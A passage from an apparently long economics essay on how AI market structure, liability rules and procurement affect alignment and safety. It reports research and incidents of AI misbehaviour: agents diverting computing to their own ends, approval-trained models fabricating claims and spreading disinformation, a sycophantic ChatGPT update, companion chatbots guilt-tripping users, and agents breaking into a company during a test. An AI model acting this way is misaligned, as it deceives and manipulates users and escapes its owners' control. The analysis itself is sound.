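These tests make the condition plausible but do not establish it for commercial products. The theorems require a small mismatch in the worst case, but the tests measured average errors. The 100 versions in the ethics and film tests were all one model given different instructions. Most importantly, a model's opinion of a film is weak evidence of what its owner wants users to do, such as buy a subscription or click on an advertisement.

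The number of providers needed depends on why they differ. If their interests are opposed, like those of the two sides in a court case, two providers can be enough for those interests to cancel out. In simulations with up to six providers, the user usually gained substantially from the addition of a second. Much of the benefit might therefore survive in a concentrated market, although the simulations used small tables of payoffs, two of them invented and one based on film ratings.

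If every developer instead aims at the user's values and misses at random, the errors cancel only in large numbers. With A possible actions and Y possible truths, the paper guarantees a mismatch of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of models exceeds

[ln(2AY) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

The formula gives 415 models for ten actions, ten possible truths, a mismatch of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. This estimate is conservative, and far fewer models might be enough if the weights are well chosen. But only a handful of laboratories train frontier models, and adding more models would not remove an error that they all share.

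### One model for everyone, or one for each user

The argument so far concerns a single user, but a provider with millions of users may want different things from each. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can adapt their models to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same model.

A small version of the argument has two investors and two providers, and both providers know which of many shares will rise. Provider A earns 1 if the first investor buys the right share and 2 if the second investor stays out of the market. Provider B earns 1 if the second investor buys the right share and 2 if the first stays out. Without advice, both investors prefer to stay out.

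If the providers must give both investors the same advice, A earns 2 by revealing nothing. If A names the share, both investors buy it and A earns only 1. B faces the same choice, so neither provider reveals anything, and competition doesn't help the investors.

If the providers can personalise their advice, A names the share to the first investor, hoping to earn 3, and B names it to the second. Each provider earns 1, less than when both were silent, but both investors get the right advice. Competing for each customer separately makes the providers reveal what they would rather hide.

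In the general result, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that has all the providers' information. The result requires that each provider's goals split into separate parts for each user, and that each user's goals be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. New users with unusual interests do not weaken the guarantee for existing users, whereas when everyone shares one model, a single new user can give a provider a reason to stop informing the others.

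A shared model can still work if each provider's goals are a weighted combination of its users' goals and the provider can reveal everything it knows. Collina and colleagues tested this stricter condition on opinion polls, with political and other demographic groups as the users. Errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger than under the personalised condition. The guarantee also depends on how much weight some provider gives to each group. With one provider, the multiplier on the error for the worst-served group was about 7 for the best model and over 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two providers reduced it by orders of magnitude. Some groups remained harder to match than others, and among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest.

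Personalisation could also help a provider tell each user whatever she wants to hear. The theorems exclude this problem by assuming that users choose models based on how much they actually benefit from them.

### Biases that all point the same way

If both advisers in the courtroom were prosecutors, neither would reveal anything. The judge would convict everyone if they stayed silent, which is worth 5/3 to each prosecutor, while revealing the truth is worth only 4/3. Adding more prosecutors would not change this.

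AI providers may share biases. For example, if they all earn more when users talk for longer, every provider's goals include a preference for long conversations, and so does any weighted average of those goals. The average could cancel that preference only if some provider benefits from short conversations, such as one that charges a fixed fee and pays for its own computing power. The variety of business models may therefore matter more than the number of companies.

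The condition also protects only the user. If the user is a fraudster, a product that perfectly matches the user's goals does not protect the victims.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a similar limit when AI agents have different goals from their owners. In the model, firms give agents computing capacity, and the agents may divert some of it to their own tasks. Diversion makes useful computing scarcer and so more valuable in production, which strengthens agents' incentive to do their assigned work. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone. That risk reduces the return to production more than it reduces the agents' reward from diversion, so it weakens the discipline that prices provide. The same economy can then have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot.

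Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values of the model's parameters. Their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimates came from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

### Training models to win approval

In Collina and colleagues' model, users reward providers for good decisions, but real users often reward messages that sound good. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training language models to win this kind of approval. The title refers to an essay that uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

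El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages, explained what they thought and chose one.

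One method trained the model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

Training usually made the models more persuasive, so that they won more than half of their comparisons with untrained models. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3 per cent with the first method and 55.9 per cent with the second, while Qwen's won barely more than half with either. The trained models won between 52.4 and 54.9 per cent of the votes in elections, and between 52.4 and 57.5 per cent of comparisons on social media. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent.

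GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages in which it found each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Trained on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
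| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten rows, which matches the paper's count, and in 18 of 20 comparisons when the two training methods are counted separately. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 15 per cent with one method and 29 per cent with the other, even though Llama's posts became more popular.

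Some of the increases sound larger than they are because they are reported as relative changes. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 per cent, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's misleading sales claims rose by 14 per cent, or about one more misleading pitch in every three hundred. The paper's summary pairs this 14 per cent with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. It also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

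Some of the changes could be due to chance. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024 pitches, a difference that could easily arise between two samples of that size. The misleading claims also brought Qwen almost no extra sales, so this case does not show Qwen succeeding by being less honest. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to attribute to chance.

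The results also depend on how the audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar characteristics instead of personal biographies, training still increased populism by 19 per cent and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent.

The simulated audiences judged messages without checking them against the source. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In another, it raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. A buyer who received a plastic case might complain or return it, but few readers would notice the error in the death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabricated claims, which would reduce the problem.

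The experiment always has two competing messages, so it cannot show whether more rivals would make the problem better or worse. It tests the effect of rewarding approval, which can happen under any market structure. A monopolist could train a model in the same way to persuade people to buy something they would not otherwise buy.

### Products that please their users

The same problem appeared in a well-known commercial product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had seemed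 to like the update. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

The flattery was so obvious that users publicly ridiculed it, and a company with capable rivals had good reason to act quickly. Milder flattery might have raised satisfaction scores without causing complaints. Some customers also like a warm and agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers.

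Developers can also tune models to please the people who vote on public leaderboards. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used to compare models. They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Large developers also received far more of the voting data than most others, and could use it to train their models for the leaderboard.

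Testing many versions of a model can raise its score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good, but chance typically moves each measured rating by 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. On the leaderboard's scale, that makes a model appear likely to win 53 per cent of comparisons against an equally good one. A company that can afford to test more versions gets a larger boost, so competition for rank can favour big developers without improving their products.

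Companies that make companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, have a more direct reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps and found that in more than a third, the chatbot used tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company planning for the long term might avoid them.

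Users can choose among many companion apps, and developers can launch new ones cheaply by building on existing models. The manipulation persists despite this choice, as the convex-hull argument would predict when most of the apps profit from longer conversations. One of the six, a wellness app, did not use these tactics. Some families have sued over harm they attribute to chatbots.

### Do larger developers score better on safety?

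Independent scorecards rate each developer as a whole, unlike the comparisons so far, which concern particular behaviours. One is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta was fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last.

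The top three are the developers that Goldstein and Salib most confidently place at the frontier. If the nine companies were ranked at random, those three would take the first three places once in 84 times. That suggests a link between market position and safety scores, but the link is fragile because it depends on which companies count as leaders. xAI, which Goldstein and Salib say is "perhaps" at the frontier, came seventh.

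Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, yet they scored below Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been losing money. Transparency does not closely follow market position. The Stanford-led *Foundation Model Transparency Index* of December 2025 gave its highest score, 95 out of 100, to IBM, which is profitable but not a leading seller of frontier models. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

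Even a clear link between success and safety would have several possible explanations. Successful developers can afford more safety researchers, and they spread the cost over more customers, as in Daughety and Reinganum's model. Safety may also lead to success, if cautious businesses prefer suppliers they trust. A company's founders could influence both. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, so its high score may reflect their beliefs more than its size or the number of its rivals.

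The way organisations produce these scores could also favour large companies. According to Fortune (2025), reviewers for the institute's previous index used public documents and a survey that only five of the eight companies answered. A developer with a large policy department can publish more documents and answer more questions without making its models safer. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models behave in use.

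Relative scores can also hide a fall in standards across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found the four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute also notes that all four gradually abandoned bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Competition for customers is one possible reason, but political pressure and changes in the companies' own views could also explain these shifts.

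Changes in rank over time are slightly better evidence than a single ranking, because a company's founders and home country usually stay the same. Between the two latest editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These moves took about seven months, so managers' decisions, or changes in how reviewers assessed the companies, are more likely explanations than changes in company size.

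Narrower markets might be more informative. Many developers offer good models in English, but fewer do in Icelandic or Swahili. Researchers could test whether a company's safeguards are weaker in languages where it has fewer rivals. They would have to account for the smaller amount of training text in those languages, which could make safeguards less reliable even if the developer tried equally hard in every language.

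## Can liability make up for weak competition?

A court can make a company pay for a failure even if no customers left because of it. This could matter a great deal for AI products, because buyers miss many failures and some victims are not buyers. With no liability, the victim bears the loss. Under negligence, the seller pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays whether or not it was careless.

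The neutrality result implies that a seller chooses the same level of safety under any of these rules if harm rises in proportion to use and buyers know the risk. The choice of rule starts to affect safety when buyers misjudge the risk.

### Buyers who underestimate the risk

Michael Spence showed in 1977 that a seller without liability responds to what buyers believe. Geistfeld (1997) explains in *Products Liability* that such a seller spends on safety until the last dollar lowers buyers' estimate of expected harm by a dollar. In the transcription example, a second pass costs 2 cents and prevents 5 cents of harm. If clinics think errors do only a third of the harm they actually do, they will pay less than 1.7 cents extra for the second pass, so the company will not offer it. Under strict liability, the company avoids the full 5 cents in liability by running the second pass, whatever clinics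 believe.

Geistfeld thinks buyers usually underestimate product risks because they mostly use products without anything going wrong. If an unsafe design doubles the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a customer could use the product for years without noticing the difference. Even well-informed buyers may undervalue safety if an insurer would cover their losses.

The best liability rule depends on how much market power sellers have. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) finds that when buyers underestimate a product's risk, strict liability is best if sellers have no market power, negligence is better if they have a lot, and no liability may be better still if they have even more. A firm with market power sells too little, and buyers who underestimate the risk partly make up the shortfall by buying more than they otherwise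 would. Strict liability removes this offset because the price then includes the whole expected harm.

For example, suppose buyers want 10 − p units when the full price, as they see it, is p. A careful product costs 2 to make and causes expected harm of 2 per unit. A careless one costs 1 and causes expected harm of 3.1. Buyers notice only a quarter of any harm they must bear.

Under strict liability, the seller makes the careful product and bears its full cost of 4. Under negligence, the seller makes the careful product to avoid paying damages, and buyers behave as if the full cost were 2.5. With no liability, the seller makes the careless product, which buyers treat as costing about 1.8. The table shows the total benefit to buyers and sellers after subtracting all harm. The two sellers compete by choosing quantities.

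| Number of sellers | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 18.0 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Two | 16.0 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| One | 13.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 |

The monopolist's customers buy 3 units under strict liability and 4.1 without liability, while the efficient quantity is 6. In this example, the extra sales are worth more than the lost safety. But the careless product is only slightly worse than the careful one. If the careless product caused harm of 4 instead of 3.1, having no liability would give the worst result in every row.

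This is a weak argument for sparing AI companies from liability. It relies on customers' mistakes to make up for high prices, when a competition authority could tackle the prices directly. Korinek and Vipra found that AI prices were close to running costs in 2024, which is closer to the first row of the table than the last. And if a product harms people other than its buyers, extra sales add to that harm.

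*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) explains that American courts typically use strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a bottle of soft drink, and negligence for design defects, which affect every unit. A flaw in an AI model resembles a design defect, because every customer uses a copy of the same model. A victim suing in an American court may therefore have to show that the developer could reasonably have done better.

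### Does competition reduce the need for liability?

Customers' ability to leave a careless seller may reduce the need for liability, but *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) finds that this depends on what makes the market competitive. In the paper's model, sellers have reputations to protect. Buyers take less care when they expect full compensation, so it can be best for the seller to pay for only part of the harm.

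When rival products become more alike, prices fall and a firm has less profit to lose if its reputation suffers, so the best level of liability rises. When the number of firms increases, each one also has less to gain from its reputation, but the amount it could save by neglecting safety may rise or fall, so the best level of liability may too. If leading AI models are close substitutes, as the leaderboard votes suggested, this is a reason for more liability.

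*Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2010) shows how lawsuits can make reputation work better. Customers in the model cannot see whether a seller takes care, and even a careful seller sometimes has an accident. To keep the seller careful, customers must stop buying for a while after every accident, including those caused by bad luck. Both sides lose while sales are stopped. If the seller also fears damages, a shorter boycott is enough to keep it careful.

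Suppose care costs a seller 3 per period and reduces the chance of an accident from 100 to 10 per cent. An accident causes harm of 10. The seller earns a margin of 1 after paying for care, and its discount factor is 0.9. With no liability, customers must stay away for eight periods after each accident to make care worthwhile for the seller. If a careless seller has to pay damages for one accident in five, two periods are enough. If courts cannot tell who was careful, and make both careful and careless sellers pay for one accident in five, customers must stay away for three periods.

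The margin matters as much as the rule. With a margin of 2, a three-period boycott would be enough to keep the seller careful, even without liability. With a margin of 0.5, no boycott would be enough, because the seller would have too little future profit to lose. If careless sellers also had to pay damages in one case out of five, a five-period boycott would be enough at that lower margin. In this example, liability helps most where competition has made margins thin.

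Ganuza and colleagues prefer negligence because a careful seller pays no damages under it. Chen, Li and Tian (2022), in *Reputation and liability in experience goods markets with imperfect monitoring*, assume that courts spend more when they must judge how careful a seller was, so they instead prefer strict liability whenever it is enough to make the seller careful. If care is expensive, a seller that must also pay for harm that occurs despite its care may not find care worthwhile, and negligence may be the only rule that works. Few judges can tell whether a laboratory tested a model thoroughly enough, which favours strict liability for AI, at least until the industry has established standards.

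Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for many products the benefits of liability may not justify its costs, partly because firms that sell unsafe products lose sales anyway. Daughety and Reinganum point out that this argument relies on buyers being able to see how safe a product is. It is therefore weak for AI errors that users never discover.

### Harm that grows faster than use

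The usual models assume that using a product twice as much does twice the harm, so they leave out harm that accumulates, like mercury from eating fish. An AI companion might be harmless for half an hour a day but damaging for six hours. Or an assistant might learn a few unimportant facts about a user each day until it has enough information for someone to impersonate her.

Daughety and Reinganum often use the case where harm rises with the square of use, so that one unit does harm of 1, two units 4 and three units 9. The third unit adds 5, while the average harm per unit is 3. A buyer who bears the harm will take the third unit only if its price is low enough to make up for the 5. Because the seller charges the same price for every unit, it gives up revenue of 5 on each of the three units, or 15 in total. Under strict liability it would instead pay compensation of 9.

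The seller therefore prefers strict liability. It may even break a negligence standard on purpose, so that buyers know it will have to compensate them. Under strict liability, it also chooses the right level of safety for the amount it sells, however many firms there are, as long as each firm's product causes harm separate from the others'. Competition authorities can then focus on increasing output and leave safety to the courts.

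This fails when several firms' products add to the same harm. Let eᵢ be the exposure that firm i causes and E the total exposure from all firms, and suppose the total harm is E². If a court makes each firm pay in proportion to the exposure it caused, firm i pays (eᵢ/E) × E² = eᵢE.

If the firm causes a little more exposure, its bill rises at the rate E + eᵢ, while total harm rises at 2E. The other firms pay the difference. With n identical firms, eᵢ is E/n, so each firm pays for only (n + 1)/(2n) of the harm it adds. Daughety and Reinganum correct this by multiplying each firm's bill by 2n/(n + 1). The table assumes a total exposure of 4, which makes total harm 16.

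| Firms | Multiplier | Rate at which a firm's bill rises, without multiplier | With multiplier | Total paid by all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8 | 8 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 6 | 8 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 5 | 8 | 25.6 |

Victims receive 16 in each case, and the state keeps the rest. The multiplier stays below 2 however many firms there are. It gives firms the right incentive for safety at a given level of output, but doesn't correct that level.

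Courts have used a simpler version of this idea. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let victims recover damages from drug makers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not show which company had made the drug that harmed them. AI could cause similar problems. Suppose scammers use four voice-cloning services, and people gradually stop trusting genuine phone calls. Nobody can tell which service produced a particular recording, and each new scam does more damage than the last. If the harm grew with the square of exposure, each provider should pay 1.6 times its market share of the damages.

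The court would have to measure each firm's exposure rather than its sales. If it charged each of the four firms a quarter of the total harm, a firm's bill would rise at a rate of only 2 when it became less careful, compared with 5 under exposure shares and 8 with the multiplier. A provider that blocked nearly all scams would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Regulators could estimate exposure by testing how often each service complies with suspicious requests and multiplying that rate by how much the service is used. But they would struggle to do this for downloadable models, whose makers may not know who runs them.

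The formula also assumes that harm rises with the square of the number of scams. If ten scams do exactly ten times as much harm as one, each firm's share of the total harm already equals the harm it causes, and a multiplier would overcharge it.

Cumulative harm can weaken the case for more suppliers. Customers can reduce the risk by spreading their purchases over more firms when each product does its own separate harm, but not when all the products add to the same harm. In that case, if each firm also has fixed production costs, Daughety and Reinganum find that one firm with a regulated price or subsidised production is better for society than several firms.

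### Harm larger than a firm's assets

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. Liability gives that person no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000.

Strict liability can fail to make a developer take worthwhile precautions when a disaster would cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose an AI developer could spend $40 million to reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. The precaution would save society $100 million on average. But if the developer has $3 billion to pay damages, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $30 million (1 per cent of $3 billion), so the developer would not spend the $40 million.

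A negligence rule would work better here if it required the precaution. By taking it, the developer would avoid liability and save 2 per cent of $3 billion, or $60 million. Shavell finds the same advantage in general, but if this developer had less than $2 billion in assets, it would not take the precaution under either rule.

For very large harms, liability works better in a concentrated market because large companies have more to lose. Google could pay damages that would bankrupt a start-up. But a large company can move risky work to a subsidiary or a small supplier, leaving victims with a claim against a firm that has little money.

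Insurance could cover harm that a firm can't pay for, but firms with limited assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that the buyer would not otherwise have to bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this may keep out firms with few assets, including some that should operate. For AI, such a rule could therefore improve safety by making the market more concentrated.

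Compulsory insurance also works well only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. Otherwise, insurance gives a firm less reason to be careful. Insurers can more easily check whether a factory has sprinklers than whether an AI laboratory's safety tests would catch a deceptive model.

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other companies are selling AI cover, including Armilla, which worked with underwriters at Lloyd's of London to launch a policy in 2025 for losses from chatbot errors. Where exclusions spread, a small company that builds on someone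 else's model will have only its own assets to pay claims.

Users may also be unable to pay. A fraudster who clones a voice has usually spent the money or disappeared. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) concludes that users should pay for the harm they cause if they can afford to, and that if they can't, and are otherwise alike, the best rule makes the manufacturer pay the rest. But AI users differ widely. Making the provider compensate fraudsters' victims raises the price for honest customers too, unless the provider can tell them from fraudsters.

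### Proof, contracts and legal costs

Victims must also prove their claims. Someone who took bad medical advice from a chatbot may need to show that the advice was wrong, that it caused the injury, and perhaps that the developer was careless. The developer holds most of the evidence, such as training records and test results. If only one victim in five can prove a valid claim, a developer expects to pay for a fifth of the harm. A court could in principle restore the incentive by multiplying successful awards by five, but larger awards are more likely to exceed the developer's assets.

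Sellers can avoid some liability through contracts. A competitive seller would offer a guarantee if customers valued it at more than it cost to provide. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) shows why a firm may refuse to offer one when its heaviest users benefit most from its product and also have the most accidents. The paper's main example is a monopolist.

Suppose half of a coding tool's customers are light users who expect to lose 1 dollar each from its mistakes, and half are heavy users who expect to lose 5. The light users are the marginal buyers. A guarantee would cost the seller an average of 3 dollars per customer, but the seller could raise the price by only 1 dollar without losing the light users, so it disclaims liability. It also won't spend 1 dollar per customer on testing that would halve the losses, because light users would pay only 50 cents more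 for the improvement. If the law made the seller liable despite the contract, the testing would save it 1.50 dollars per customer, so it would do the testing.

A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms with a model provider, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard ones. Banks also use standard terms with their own customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

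Liability may itself increase concentration. A lawsuit that costs $5 million to defend would take 10 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 million, but 0.1 per cent if it is $5 billion. The costs of safety work favour large firms in a similar way. *Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) finds that when buyers underestimate risk, firms have the strongest incentive to merge under strict liability and the weakest under no liability.

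Safety is a design cost in the model, so larger firms gain more from the extra spending that liability prompts. Liability has a modest effect on mergers. With one set of plausible values in the model's formulas, a merger in a ten-firm industry is profitable if it includes at least eight firms under strict liability, compared with nine under no liability. These thresholds are high because firms outside the merger expand and take some of its customers.

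### The law in December 2026

The European Union is about to make AI developers liable without proof of carelessness. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text excluded that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added it.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A chatbot that occasionally gives a wrong answer may not be defective if everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes. But the directive makes proof easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity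 makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true. A seller cannot contract out of this liability to an injured person.

According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a manufacturer can be liable after the sale for a faulty update or a missing security update, for as long as it controls the software. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, so a travel agency or hospital supplier cannot avoid liability by referring victims to the provider of the underlying model.

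The directive does not cover much of the harm that AI agents could do. EUbusiness lists the losses covered by the directive as personal injury, property damage and damage to data. An agent that books the wrong flights or makes bad investments costs its user money without causing any of these. The directive also protects only individuals, so a company whose systems an agent damages needs another legal basis for its claim.

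National governments must put the directive into their own law, and some are late. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government took comments on its draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally cannot use the directive against a private company.

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025). The Commission proposed it in 2022 but saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission officially withdrew the proposal in October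 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the existing AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the law to cover testing and development too. That might matter in cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. The Product Liability Directive would probably not have covered it, even if the new rules had already applied to products on sale, because OpenAI's agents caused it during a test and the victim was a company.

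In the United States, families have relied mostly on existing state law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

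The settlements compensate families sooner than a trial would have, but they leave open what level of care a chatbot company owes its users. Other customers also learn less from a settlement than they would from a verdict. In the model by Ganuza and colleagues, customers who can see verdicts can boycott the sellers that courts have found liable without also boycotting careful sellers that were unlucky.

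Congress is considering a broader rule, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In early December the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer did not want the model to attack anyone, but it might not cover a scam in which the model does what its user asks.

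## Can large buyers raise standards through procurement?

A customer that spends enough can set conditions before it buys, whereas a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Unlike most small customers, a government department or a large bank can test a model on its own documents, write the accuracy it needs into the contract, and switch providers if the model doesn't meet it.

Suppose a thorough test of a medical model costs $20,000, and acting on the results would save each clinic $3,000. No single clinic would pay for the test, but a health service that buys for 100 clinics would, because it would save $300,000.

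Size also makes a threat to leave more effective. Suppose a provider could fix an error for a one-time cost of $30 million. A department spends $80 million a year on the model, $40 million of which is profit for the provider, and will leave unless the provider fixes the error. The provider would rather spend $30 million once than lose $40 million a year. If the same revenue came from 80,000 small firms that could not detect the error, the provider would lose nothing by ignoring it.

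Because much safety work is a fixed cost, the provider can then offer the improved model to its other customers at almost no extra cost to itself. It will often do so, since running a second, worse model also costs money. But it may hold the improvement back if it can charge extra for it. Safeguards that cost money on every use, such as human review of each answer, are also unlikely to reach customers who don't pay for them.

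### When a minimum standard helps

A buyer that rejects everything below a certain quality sets a minimum standard for its own suppliers. Economists have mostly studied a stricter policy, in which the government bans anyone from selling products below the minimum quality.

Hayne Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* analysed such bans. In his model, as the blog Healthcare Economist describes it, buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, so every seller receives the same price, which depends on average quality. That price is too low for some of the best sellers, who have the highest costs, so they leave.

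For example, suppose sellers' quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a seller of quality q sells only if the price is at least q². Buyers pay (2 − y) times the average quality when y units are on sale. Without a standard, only sellers with a quality below 0.67 take part. The average quality is 0.33, the price is 0.44, and the total benefit after costs is 0.27. A minimum quality of 0.4 removes the worst sellers. The price rises to 0.98, which brings in nearly all the best sellers, and the total benefit rises to 0.40. A minimum of 0.7 raises average quality further, but it leaves fewer than half as many sellers as without a standard, and the total benefit falls to 0.25.

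In Leland's analysis, a standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, when they would buy nearly as much at a higher price, and when quality is cheap to supply. Software fits the last condition better than medicine, because a provider can copy a safer model for free once it has built one. Leland also finds that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, which is a reason for buyers to write the standards themselves.

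Michael Metzger shows in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission that a minimum standard is not always desirable if good sellers have lower costs than bad ones. This could apply to AI, since a large laboratory may be able to supply a safe model at a lower cost per user than a small laboratory can. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (2018), standards drive out sellers who fail to deliver what they promise, but buyers end up worse off because the remaining sellers face less competition.

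Sellers in Leland's model cannot change their quality. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that pay in advance for higher quality and then compete on price. A minimum standard forces the worst firms to improve. The better firms also improve to keep their products distinct, but the quality gap still narrows, so price competition increases. Prices fall relative to quality, and all buyers gain, including those who would have bought a product above the minimum anyway.

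Valletti (2000) finds the opposite in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*. When firms compete by choosing quantities, even a mild standard lowers the total benefit. The AI market is closer to this case when computing power is scarce.

### Standards that keep newcomers out

A standard can also prevent price competition from starting. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, study an established firm that sells the best possible product, with a quality of 1, and a newcomer that must pay a fixed cost to enter. Higher quality costs nothing extra. Buyers' taste for quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1. Without regulation, the newcomer chooses a quality of 0.57, because a product more like the established firm's would start a price war. If the minimum z is higher than that, the newcomer chooses z and earns

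z(1 − z)/(4 − z)²

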